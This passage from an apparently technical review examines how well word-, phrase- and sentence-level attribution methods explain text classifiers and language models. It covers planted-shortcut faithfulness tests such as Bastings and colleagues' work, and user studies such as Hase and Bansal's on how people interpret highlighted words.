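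Ju and colleagues tested each explanation method by removing the 10 and 20 per cent of words it ranked highest and averaging the fall in BERT's confidence over two datasets. A larger fall indicates a better explanation. Using a hierarchical version increased the fall from 52.5 to 63.6 points for leave-one-out and from 62.5 to 68.5 for LIME. The fall for HEDGE was 54.7 points. On both datasets, allowing only adjacent merges did worse than allowing any merge, which is direct evidence against the connecting rule.

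Jin and colleagues had found the opposite tendency in sentiment analysis, where replacing more distant neighbours soon stopped improving their scores. The results are compatible, since short film reviews need fewer long-distance links than pairs of sentences do. Ju and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the removal test tends to favour methods that also remove words. They ran no human study. Groups of scattered words don't form a tree that a reader can follow along the text, so their display gives each newly merged group its own row.

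### Whole sentences as units

Scoring every word in a long document is slow, and the result is hard to read. The simplest remedy is to score sentences instead. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, compare two ways to do this with SHAP. The indirect way adds up the scores of the words in a sentence. The direct way removes whole sentences and computes a Shapley value for each.

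When Zafar and colleagues repeated SHAP ten times on the same input, the top sentences scored the direct way agreed more often across runs than the top tokens did, in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. With the indirect way, sentences often varied more than tokens. Across separately trained models, sentence scores agreed better on film reviews and medical abstracts, but token scores agreed better on Wikipedia articles.

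Zafar and colleagues also asked people to label texts themselves, with the most important words highlighted, the most important sentences highlighted, or no highlights.

| Task | No highlights | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, accuracy | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Wikipedia articles, accuracy | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

"More Than Words" concludes that sentences are significantly more effective than tokens, but its accuracy figures don't support this. After correction for multiple comparisons, accuracy with words and sentences did not differ significantly on either dataset, and on film reviews people were most accurate without any highlights. On Wikipedia articles, people with sentence highlights did work faster, averaging 2,047 seconds against 3,134.

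Sentence scores have since become common for generative models, whose prompts can be very long. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences, using at most 1,000 altered copies of each prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) instead scores tokens and aggregates those scores by sentence.

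The best unit depends on the method. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces the outputs of AI agents back to earlier turns of a conversation, compared words and sentences for three attribution methods. Two worked better with sentences. The third, AttnTrace, worked better with words, finding 28 percentage points more of the true sources on one benchmark. But using words required so many more model calls that *Tokengeist* used sentences for all three.

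### MExGen: from paragraphs down to words

Sarpong and Commey point out that hierarchical methods for language models require someone to choose the granularity in advance. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) partly avoids this by starting with large spans of text and dividing them only where it seems worthwhile. Its system, MExGen, explains the summaries and answers a model generates from a supplied document.

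If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen explains the average log probability of the tokens in the original answer, which it holds fixed. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) calls this span-level attribution, because the explained output is a whole passage rather than one token. If the model returns only text, MExGen measures how similar each new answer is to the original.

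MExGen scores the paragraphs or sentences, picks the few with the highest scores, divides those into phrases or words, and scores again. The other sentences stay whole. Its version of LIME needs only about five or ten damaged copies per unit. It removes a few units at a time, so the copies stay much closer to the real document than LIME's usual ones.

To test the scores, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the top-ranked units, up to 20 per cent of the text, and measured the change in the answer. MExGen beat PartitionSHAP, a SHAP variant that groups tokens into spans, on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3 answering questions about short passages, MExGen scored 56.4 and PartitionSHAP scored 38.5. Simple leave-one-out within MExGen scored 54.9, so most of the gain doesn't depend on a sophisticated attribution method.

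Another method is to ask a model to rank the units of its own input by importance. DeepSeek-V3's rankings scored 10.5 on one set of news summaries and 13.5 on another, while MExGen's scored 12.7 and 14.1.

In a study with 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57 per cent thought explanations based on text similarity were more faithful, while 35 per cent thought those based on log probability were. Text similarity was preferred by 64 per cent and log probability by 31 per cent. In the automatic tests, log probability had performed well whichever measure was used to evaluate the explanations, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend it where it is available. People's impressions of faithfulness therefore may not match measured faithfulness.

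### CafGa: letting the user draw the boundaries

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng et al., 2025) lets the user decide how to segment the text. The tool first splits it into words, sentences or paragraphs, and the user can then isolate any phrase of interest. The tool removes these segments in different combinations, collects ten model responses for each combination, and estimates a Shapley value for each segment.

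In the CafGa example, GPT-4o mini advised against a restaurant for a customer who won't eat raw meat. Sentence scores identified the two relevant sentences but didn't show whether the model's answer depended on steak tartare being the only dish. The user then separated "specialize in steak tartare" from "signature and only dish", and both phrases scored high. CafGa's fidelity measure, which tracks how the output changes as segments are removed, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

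Ten people, six of them with experience of machine learning, used CafGa to create explanations for five kinds of task. Four other experts then saw sets of three explanations, one made by a person with CafGa, one by MExGen and one by PartitionSHAP, and chose the most helpful in each set. They chose the human-made explanation 64 per cent of the time, MExGen's 28 per cent and PartitionSHAP's 8 per cent. On questions that combine several facts, they chose the human-made one 75 per cent of the time.

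These percentages are rough because there were only four judges. The study also measured helpfulness, and segments that match a person's idea of the right reasoning will seem helpful even if the model doesn't reason that way. Boyle and colleagues added the fidelity measure partly to counter this bias. They concede that this measure is somewhat circular, because the explanation and its test both rely on removing text.

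### What a unit hides, and what it cuts

Suppose a model gives the sentence "The acting is not bad, but the plot is dull" a score of 0. The sentence may have had no effect, or +0.6 for the acting may have cancelled out −0.6 for the plot. Distinguishing these cases requires scoring smaller units. MExGen splits high-scoring sentences into smaller units, so it probably wouldn't split this one.

Redundancy causes the same problem. If two sentences in a document state the same fact, leave-one-out gives both a score near 0, as it did for the words in the "or" filter. MExGen may then refine neither sentence, so its explanation would leave out the words that determined the answer.

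Small units carry the opposite risk, that a boundary will again split the pattern. If "3 out of 10" is segmented into "3 out" and "of 10", no unit contains the whole rating. Splitting text into sentences can also separate a pattern, as in "Was it bad? Not at all.", where the negation spans two sentences. If the model treats these sentences as it treated "bad" and "not" earlier, their Shapley values are again 0 and +0.6, and the sentence scores have the same error as the word scores.

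Hierarchies reduce this risk but don't remove it. HEDGE shows 39 of the 210 possible runs of consecutive words in a 20-word text, and no two of them can partly overlap. If it keeps "very good" together in "not very good", it can't also show "not very". Interaction scores between sentences would show that "Was it bad?" and "Not at all." interact, but not which of their words are responsible.

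## Faithfulness: tests with planted multi-word rules

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does, whether or not it looks sensible to people. Nobody can check this directly for an ordinary classifier, because nobody knows its true reasons. Comparing methods doesn't help much, since they often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film-review sentence containing the word "eastwood". For the same BERT model, the gradient gave this word the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the model has attached a sentiment to certain names can't tell from these scores whether it has.

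Researchers have used several substitutes for the missing truth, including human annotations and the drop in the model's confidence when the top-ranked words are deleted. These substitutes have led to conflicting recommendations. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), notes that deletion tests can produce texts unlike those the model learned from, remove useful context, or detect only one kind of dependence.

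Bastings and colleagues avoid the problem by planting a rule in the training data. If the model learns the rule, they know which words determined the label and can check whether an attribution method ranks those words highest.

### Three rules and a mixed training set

The rules use special tokens that never occur in the original texts:

- **Single token.** A text with "#0" has label 0, and a text with "#1" has label 1.
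- **Token in context.** "#0" and "#1" decide the label in the same way, but only if a further special token also appears in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** Both "#0" and "#1" appear, and the one that comes first gives the label.

The two-token rules imitate real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in film reviews, where "3" alone means little and the order matters.

To plant a rule, Bastings and colleagues copy a random text from the dataset and insert the special tokens at random positions, at most 50 tokens apart for the two-token rules. They then set the label as the rule requires, regardless of what the text says. They add enough of these examples to make the dataset 20 per cent larger. For the two-token rules, they also insert just one of the tokens into some ordinary texts and leave the label unchanged. These decoys teach the model that one special token alone is not evidence for a label.

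They planted each rule in three English datasets. SST-2 has film-review sentences of about 20 tokens, IMDB has full reviews about ten times as long, and the Toxicity dataset has Wikipedia comments, of which 9 per cent are toxic. They trained a BERT model and a bidirectional LSTM on each of the nine resulting datasets.

Two checks show whether a model learned its rule. On a test set in which every text contains the planted tokens, the model should be right almost every time. A model of the same type that never saw the rule should do no better than chance on that set, which shows that the other words don't reveal the label. Every model with a planted rule scored at least 99.7 per cent, and every model without one scored 50 per cent. Averaged over the rules, accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points, so the models could still do their original task. Results were very similar when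 the rule always contradicted the text's original label.

For the two-token rules, a model could pass both checks while using only one of the tokens. It could use "#0" or "#1" and ignore the context token, or use only whichever token of the ordered pair came first. The decoys make such models less likely, because these models would misclassify the training texts that contain a lone token. But neither check measures accuracy on such texts, so the claim that the model uses both tokens rests partly on the design of the training data.

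### Precision and mean rank

Let $k$ be the number of planted tokens that make up the rule, which is 1 or 2. Precision at $k$ is the share of them that a method places in its top $k$, averaged over the test texts $D$:

$$p@k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x)\cap \mathrm{planted}(x)|}{k}.$$

A method that always finds one token of a pair and never the other scores 0.5, as does a method that finds both tokens in half of the texts and neither in the rest.

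Mean rank is how far down the list a reader has to go, on average, to reach all the planted tokens. A perfect method has a mean rank of 1 for the single-token rule and 2 for the others.

Bastings and colleagues tested several versions each of LIME, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and the plain gradient. The plain gradient is a vector for each token, which can be turned into a score by taking its length. The table gives precision averaged over the three datasets. LIME uses 3,000 altered copies here and replaces missing words with the unknown-word token. Integrated Gradients starts from BERT's mask token for BERT and from zero vectors for the LSTM.

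| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| LSTM, gradient length | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
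| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Random order | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Multi-word rules were usually harder to find. In six of the eight combinations of model and method, precision was at least 0.13 lower for both two-token rules than for the single-token rule. Both exceptions were on BERT, where gradient length found nearly everything and gradient times input did badly on all three rules. Neither two-token rule was consistently harder than the other.

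A method can do well on the single-token rule and poorly on the other rules. For the LSTM on IMDB, gradient times input found the single token every time, but its precision on the token-in-context rule was only 0.35. Its mean rank on that rule was 212, worse than the 161 expected from a random order. In many texts, at least one planted token must have been near the bottom of the list, below words that had nothing to do with the label. This can happen with signed scores, because a word with a negative score ranks below every word with a score of zero.

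Mean ranks also show how far down a method's ranking a reader must look to find every planted token. For the ordered pair on IMDB, gradient length on BERT had a perfect mean rank of 2. LIME had a mean rank of 56 and Integrated Gradients 82, although both had precision above 0.6. So these two methods typically ranked one token near the top and the other far below it, among ordinary words.

### Some failures have nothing to do with interactions

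On BERT, Integrated Gradients found the single planted token in only 29 per cent of SST-2 texts when it used a zero baseline, which Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text. Interactions between planted tokens cannot explain this low rate, because there was only one. With BERT's mask token as the baseline, the rate rose to 71 per cent.

Other settings mattered as much. Averaging the gradient's coordinates, which lets positive and negative numbers cancel, reduced the gradient's precision for the single token on BERT from 0.99 to about 0.4. With LIME, replacing words with the unknown-word token usually worked better than deleting them. For token in context on SST-2, LIME's precision on BERT was 0.88 with replacement and 0.63 with deletion. Increasing LIME's copies from 100 to 1,000 helped a good deal, especially on long texts, but going to 3,000 added little.

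Bastings and colleagues recommend gradient length over the more complex methods for finding simple word combinations in BERT. The recommendation applies only to BERT, since gradient length was the worst of the four methods on the LSTM. The results come from one training run per model, and the planted tokens have no other meaning, which may make them easier to find than a word like "not". The experiment didn't include SHAP or any method designed for interactions.

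### Full marks without the rule

A method gets a perfect score for the ordered pair if "#0" and "#1" are at the top of its list. But the list doesn't show that the model needed both tokens, or that their order decided the label.

Suppose a model has learned the ordered pair perfectly and outputs +1 for "#1 … #0", −1 for "#0 … #1", and 0 if either token is missing. In the first text, each token has a Shapley value of +½ for label 1. In the second, each has −½, which is +½ for label 0. If the display shows support for the predicted label, as is common, the two texts get the same highlights even though their labels are opposite. A token-in-context rule would also give its two tokens ½ each, as would a model that adds half a point for each token, for the same reason that the three spam filters looked alike.

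Gradient length, the most successful method on BERT, provides even less information, because a length is never negative and so can't show which label a token supports. Researchers have sometimes rejected the method for this reason. It did well here because the test only measures whether a method finds the tokens that matter.

An interaction score would show that "#0" and "#1" work together, but not that their order matters. In the ideal model, their interaction is +1 in favour of the predicted label, whichever token comes first. Deleting words leaves the others in their original sequence, so no set of deletions from a single text can test what would happen if two words changed places. Someone has to suspect that order matters, swap the tokens and run the model again.

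Precision and mean rank therefore measure only whether an explanation finds the words in a rule, not whether it states the rule. Bastings and colleagues themselves write that a list of word scores doesn't reveal the model's logic, "nor does it reveal interactions between input features". Finding the words is still useful, because a developer who sees "#0" and "#1" at the top of a list knows where to start experimenting.

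### Known sources in larger models

Researchers have since built similar tests for language models that answer questions from supplied passages. In one that Sun describes, the passage contradicts what the model learned in training. If the model answers "Havana" without the passage but "Accra" when given a passage that says "Accra", the answer shows that the model used the passage. In other versions, two passages support different answers or one is irrelevant. Across four datasets and five models, gradient-based methods did poorly at identifying which source the model had used. MechLight, which uses signals from particular attention heads, did best in most cases. Every method's results depended on the passage's position in the input and the input's length.

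*The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven attribution methods by hiding a relevant piece of text in a long, irrelevant one, and found that the methods gave weight to the irrelevant part. Both tests have a known answer, as the planted rules do, but the answer is a location in the text, so they don't test whether an explanation shows how the words there combine.

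### Tokens, token pairs and span pairs

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares single-token explanations with two kinds that show relations between words. A token pair links a word in one part of the input to a word in another, and a span pair links runs of words in the same way. Sun's 2026 thesis reprints the comparison as a chapter.

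Both tasks have a two-part input. In SNLI, the model judges whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In FEVER, it judges a claim against evidence in the same way. The models were BERT and BART, a transformer that can also generate text. For each type of explanation, Sun and colleagues used three techniques, based on Shapley values, attention weights and Integrated Gradients. This gave 12 comparisons across the two tasks and two models.

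Sun and colleagues derived the span pairs from the token pairs. The Louvain algorithm, which finds tightly connected groups in a network, sorts the words into groups by their pair scores. Neighbouring words in a group form spans, and a span pair's score is the average of the token-pair scores inside it. Because the top span pair contains more words than the top token, the researchers let the single-token and token-pair explanations include as many distinct tokens as the span pairs.

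| Measure | What it records | Which type did best |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | how often the prediction changes when the model loses the top tokens | single tokens in 7 of 12, token pairs in 5 |
| Sufficiency | whether the top tokens alone preserve the prediction | span pairs in 7 of 12, single tokens in 3 |
| Agreement with people | overlap with the words that annotators marked | span pairs in 8 of 12, token pairs in 4 |
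| Simulatability | how much the explanations help a second model predict the first one's outputs | span pairs in 10 of 12, single tokens in 2 |
| Complexity | how evenly the scores are spread, with uneven scores counting as simpler | span pairs and single tokens, about equal |

The paper is inconsistent about two of these results. Its formula for sufficiency counts predictions that stay the same, so higher values should be better, but its charts label lower values as better. For simulatability, the text reports 9 wins for span pairs, while the tables show 10.

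Span pairs ranked first on more measures than the other types, but never on comprehensiveness. Sun and colleagues think they missed first place there because spans include words that make the phrase readable without affecting the prediction. The simulatability test used a trained model in place of human readers. Span pairs raised the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by up to 7.9 points, but single tokens produced the largest gain, 8.3 points.

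Comprehensiveness and sufficiency don't show whether the relations in an explanation are real. To compute them, Sun and colleagues break the pairs into a set of tokens, then mask that set or keep only that set. An explanation that linked the right words in the wrong way would get the same result.

The Shapley-based pair score isn't an interaction in the sense used earlier, either. It averages a word's contribution over all orders, counting it as zero unless the other word has already arrived, and then averages the results for the two words. For the spam filters, this gives ½ for "A and B", 0 for "A or B" and ¼ for the filter that adds half a point per word, even though the words in that last filter don't interact. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the format of an explanation than about the benefit of measuring joint effects.

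Sun and colleagues did separate finding words from connecting them, by also checking whether the explanations linked the same words or spans as the annotators had. For BERT on SNLI, the best agreement was about 80 per cent on single words but 57 per cent on links. On FEVER, agreement on links never exceeded 29 per cent. Span pairs matched the annotators' links better than token pairs did in all 12 comparisons. As before, agreement with people doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful to the model.

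### Real failures of language models

Planted rules are simpler than most of what a language model does. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead studied mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on four standard benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions, GAIA2 for multi-step tasks with tools, MATH for mathematics and EvalPlus for programming. The models had 4 billion parameters for GAIA2 and 0.6 billion for the other three benchmarks.

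Their method starts at the first token where the answer goes wrong. It asks why the model preferred this token to one that would have been right, and divides the difference between the two logits among the input tokens:

$$\Delta\ell=\ell(\text{wrong token})-\ell(\text{right token}).$$

A positive score means that an input token pushed the model towards the mistake. Tan and colleagues calculate the scores by passing the difference backwards through the network, layer by layer. They can also record how it moves between token positions, which produces an attribution graph.

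In one case, the user asked for a travel plan and added, "You are not allowed to use any commas." The smallest model wrote a comma anyway. According to the scores, the word "commas" in the instruction did not make that model less likely to write one, whereas it clearly did in the 4-billion-parameter model. Giving too little weight to a relevant token was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

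Tan and colleagues sorted the failures into three groups by whether the cause was visible in the input scores, only in the graph, or in neither. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the input scores showed the cause of most failures. On MATH, many failures remained unexplained even with the graph. They analysed 57 failures from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH in more detail, and the cause was visible in the input scores for 34 of them (60 per cent).

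In the first round of annotation, annotators could use the scores or the graph to explain 18 of 21 failures on IFEval, 12 of 19 on EvalPlus and 5 of 16 on MATH. This suggests that roughly 38 per cent of failures (21 of 56) were visible in neither. These counts and the 57 failures come from different stages of the study, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a reliable share for the graph alone. Deciding whether a failure was visible also took human judgement, and in the first round two annotators agreed on the group in only 47 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. After discussing their definitions, they agreed on 88 per cent of 34 EvalPlus failures.

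Words acting together do not explain all the invisible failures. In one, the model had to continue "$(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$" and chose the digit 0 instead of the correct 1. Tan and colleagues suspect that the error lies in the network's internal calculation, which their graphs are too coarse to show. In another MATH case, the model's preference for the wrong token came mostly from the marker that opens every input, and hardly at all from the reasoning in the text.

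In one failure on IFEval, the graph showed when a competition between parts of the input was decided, which a list of final scores could not show. After repeating the user's request, the model should have written a name in double angle brackets, but it started again with "First". In the input scores, the words about brackets rightly counted against this mistake. The graph showed that they did so strongly in the middle of the network, but that "First" gained more support in the later layers.

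All these shares describe only a selected set of failures. Tan and colleagues kept a failure only if the model clearly preferred the wrong token and they could find a replacement token that put the model back on the right track. About 196 of 926 failures, roughly a fifth, met both conditions. The study mostly excludes mistakes that build up over several steps.

They also tested whether the scores identify tokens that matter. In 60 randomly chosen failures from all four benchmarks, masking the top-ranked tokens always made the model drop the wrong token, after an average of 1.7 tokens were masked. Scores based on the plain gradient needed 3.7 and succeeded in 97 per cent of cases. A random sample of this size probably includes failures that the annotators couldn't explain, so the scores seem to identify influential words even when a reader can't tell from them what went wrong. The test is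 lenient, however, because it counts a case as a success even if the model switches to another wrong token.

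## Comprehension: what people infer from highlighted words

Word scores leave out how words combine, but readers may be able to infer this themselves. Someone who knows English and sees "not" and "bad" highlighted in a favourable review will assume that the classifier treated the two words together as mild praise. If readers make such inferences reliably, the omission matters less in practice.

The weak point is the assumption that the model combines words as the reader does. In the sentiment model used earlier, "not" reverses "bad", and the Shapley values for "not bad" are +0.6 for "not" and 0 for "bad". An additive model that always adds 0.6 for "not" and nothing for "bad" gives "not bad" the same output and the same scores. A reader who correctly reads "not" as a negation will expect both models to classify "not good" as unfavourable, but the additive model will classify it as favourable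 if it gives "good" a positive score.

People also need explanations most when a model departs from what they would expect, which is when their own knowledge of English misleads them. Sometimes they can spot the problem from the prediction. Janizek and colleagues' convolutional network classified "this movie was not bad" as negative, so nobody would assume it had handled the negation correctly. When a model reaches the right answer for the wrong reason, people can't detect the problem from the prediction alone.

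### Readers partly answer a different question

People infer more than the score from even a single highlighted word. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short English reviews with words shaded in red. The participants rated how important one word in each review had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The scores behind the shading were random, so the shading was the only information about importance.

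Darker words got higher ratings, as they should. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, and were higher for words with strongly positive or negative meanings. Schuff and colleagues think participants partly rated how much the words would matter to themselves, which is easier than judging how much they mattered to the model. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3, not seeing why it would be important, "even though the AI coded it as red color".

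Two further studies tested 25 German speakers on a fact-checking task and 60 people on Integrated Gradients scores. Word length affected ratings in all three studies. The effect of a word's sentiment is less certain, since it was not significant with Integrated Gradients and the German study didn't test it. Showing the scores as bars of equal width instead of coloured words removed the effect of word length, but most of the other distortions remained.

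One participant, asked to rate "it" in "took care of it", noted that the word means nothing outside the phrase "care of it". But the spaces between the words had no colour, so the participant concluded that the AI must be judging "it" by itself, and rated the word 7. This is only one comment, but it shows that colouring words separately can suggest an additive model to someone who would otherwise have thought of a phrase.

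### The effect of neighbouring words

Highlights on neighbouring words can also change how important a word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked crowdworkers the same question about 150 Wikipedia sentences. They told participants that the model was deciding whether each sentence stated a fact. The analysis covered 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores from a BART model.

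Two adjacent words, such as "ice hockey" or "New Zealand", counted as a phrase if they formed a small grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often in Wikipedia. A statistical model predicted each rating from the word's score, the gap between that score and its neighbour's, and other features such as the word's length. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish assimilation, where a strongly highlighted neighbour makes the word seem more important, from contrast, where it makes the word seem less important.

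| Neighbour | Random scores | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| On the left, same phrase | assimilation, for moderately highlighted words (p = 0.038) | no significant effect |
| On the left, not in a phrase with the word | contrast (p = 0.002) | no significant effect |
| On the right, same phrase | no significant effect | assimilation for weakly highlighted words, contrast for moderately highlighted ones (p = 0.01) |
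| On the right, not in a phrase with the word | contrast (p = 0.049) | no significant effect |

With random scores, a dark "New" made "York" seem more important, while a dark but unrelated word on either side made it seem less important. With SHAP scores, the influence came from the right-hand neighbour instead. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other, whereas random scores don't.

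The effects are probably small, though the paper gives test statistics rather than how many points a neighbour shifts a rating. For random scores, the F statistic was 581 for the word's own score, 16 for its length and at most 1.5 for any of the neighbour effects. F statistics aren't effect sizes, but a gap this wide suggests that the word's own colour mattered far more. Two of the three significant results with random scores are borderline and would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing four effects. However, the pattern was similar under several other definitions of a phrase. Jacovi and colleagues call the study a "proof of existence" for one setting, English text read by crowdworkers.

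If the effect is real, readers do interpret the highlights in terms of phrases, but this doesn't show that they recover the missing interaction. The scores were random and came from no model, so any link between "New" and "York" came from the reader. A reader can also let one word's colour affect how they judge the next without working out that "not" reverses "bad". Participants were asked how important single words were, not what the model would do if one of them were missing.

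### Phrase scores agree better with annotators

A small comparison suggests that scores for phrases look more natural to people than scores for single words. In *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers*, Buckmann and Hill (2024) trained a simple classifier of financial news on the internal states of a small language model. They marked the positive and negative parts of 30 sentences themselves and compared their marks with scores obtained by deleting parts of each sentence. The rank correlation with the first annotator's marks was 0.31 when they deleted single words and 0.66 when they deleted whole grammatical phrases.

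Some of this gain may come from cleaner masking rather than from capturing joint effects. Deleting one word often leaves an ungrammatical sentence, and Buckmann and Hill think this is why many unimportant words got scores away from zero. They are also cautious about the phrase result because phrases were hard to label. Deleting a phrase sometimes left a sentence that made no sense, or one that still expressed a sentiment but no longer concerned the original topic.

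Closer agreement with annotators doesn't show that an explanation is more faithful to the classifier. A faithful explanation of Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier would highlight "Posting" and "Host", which no annotator would mark as evidence of atheism.

### Can people predict the model?

Asking people to predict what the model will do is a better test of understanding. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two such tests with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, and the 39 sessions produced 2,166 predictions. Each session used one explanation method and one dataset, either film-review sentences classified by sentiment or census records classified by whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year.

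**Forward simulation** tests whether people can apply what they have learned about a model to new inputs. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and made their predictions again. They couldn't look back at the examples while predicting.

In **counterfactual simulation**, participants predicted the model's output for an edited version of an input. They saw the original input, its true label, the model's prediction for it and the edited version. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original prediction.

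The explanation is the only thing added between the two rounds, and it never covers the input that people have to predict. Earlier studies had often shown explanations of the test inputs, which can give the answer away. LIME, for example, displays a predicted probability. Hase and Bansal also chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions, so that participants couldn't do well just by judging the reviews.

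Without explanations, participants correctly predicted the model's output about 63 per cent of the time on reviews and 71 per cent on census records. The table gives the change in percentage points for both tests together after participants saw explanations, with 95 per cent margins of error.

| Method | What the participant sees | Reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | weights for five words or variables | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
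| Anchor | a rule under which the prediction rarely changes | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype | the most similar known case, with important features | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Decision boundary | a series of edits that reverses the prediction | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Composite | a combination of the other four | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

The only clear improvement came from LIME on census records (p = 0.014). On reviews, LIME's estimated benefit was one point (p = 0.834). When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, the only clear improvement was 9.5 points, from the prototype method in counterfactual simulation.

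The margins are wide because each combination of method and dataset rests on about four sessions. LIME's true effect on reviews could be anywhere from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 11. A rough calculation from the two margins gives a difference of 10 points, give or take 13, between LIME's effects on census records and on reviews, so the study doesn't establish that LIME works better on one than on the other. Even the clear result needs some caution, because if no method worked, at least one of the ten combinations would still have a p-value as low as 0.014 about 13 per cent of the time. The study leaves open whether word scores help people predict a text classifier's output.

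Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had made its prediction. On reviews, LIME received the highest average rating, 4.8, despite its one-point benefit. In the counterfactual test, higher ratings didn't reliably go with correct predictions. For reviews, the estimated change in accuracy when a rating rose from 4 to 5 ran from −2.9 to +5.2 points. Ratings may have some relationship to accuracy, but they are a poor substitute for measuring it. The same caution applies to studies such as CafGa's, in which judges chose the explanation they found most helpful.

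### Why text might be harder

In one counterfactual item, the model had classified the original review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept "funny" and "moment". LIME had given those two words most of the positive weight, so the prediction seemed likely to stay the same, and it did. With LIME or prototype explanations, five of six answers were right, up from three of six.

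In the second item, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" became "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the prediction changed from positive to negative. LIME's five words included all three that changed, but each had a weight below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91. If the weights are added, removing all five words could lower the output by at most 0.2, too little to reverse the prediction. Across all methods, only 7 of 13 answers were correct after people saw the explanations, and accuracy was no higher than before for any method.

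That failure could be due to an interaction. More simply, it could be because the edit added "devoid", which wasn't in the original sentence and so has no score in that sentence's explanation.

Why text might be harder in general is conjecture, since the experiment didn't test any of the possible reasons:

- Words may combine in ways that a list of scores can't show. But variables in a census record can interact too, so this alone wouldn't explain a difference. Anchor's rules can require several words at once, and Anchor did little better than LIME on reviews.
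- Every census record has the same variables, so what a person learns about one record carries over to the next. Sixteen LIME explanations of reviews cover at most 80 words, and a new review may contain none of them. This would be a limit on how many texts people see, separate from the problem of interactions.
- The edited reviews were often odd. Hase and Bansal concede that no real review would use such wording, which may have made the model's behaviour harder to guess.

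A study could separate the first reason from the others only by giving some participants word scores and others interaction scores for the same texts. None of the five methods outputs interaction scores.

### Language models in place of readers

Studies with people are slow and small, so researchers have started to use large language models as the readers. This simulator is given examples of a classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and predicts its output on new texts. *ConSim* (2025) developed such a protocol for explanations based on concepts, which are broader themes extracted from a network's internal states. In September 2026, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues repeated those experiments in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, extended them to word scores, and found that simulators can predict the classifier's output largely without using the explanations.

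As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5. On several of the six datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when given only the task and the class names, with no examples, predictions or explanations. They must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier just by doing the task themselves. A high score therefore doesn't show that a simulator learned anything from an explanation.

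This is clearest with the IMDB film reviews, where the simulators judged the sentiment themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. Given only the task and the class names, all four simulators matched the true sentiment more than 90 per cent of the time. They agreed with the classifier 45 to 53 per cent of the time, whatever information they had. Explicitly telling a simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even where it would disagree, generally lowered its score.

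LIME's word scores significantly improved the predictions of only one simulator, Qwen, and the gain was small. They made Llama's predictions worse. When Poché and colleagues compared ten attribution methods using Qwen, none of the 45 pairwise differences was significant. A test like this can't rank methods, because it can't show whether the word scores lack useful information or the simulator ignores them.

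Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" stops the simulator from answering directly, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues added a dummy explanation that did only this, and it beat every real concept method despite containing nothing about how the classifier works. They recommend that such tests include a dummy explanation, more of the classifier's errors, and tasks that the simulator can't easily solve by itself. Their own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so larger models may make more use of explanations.

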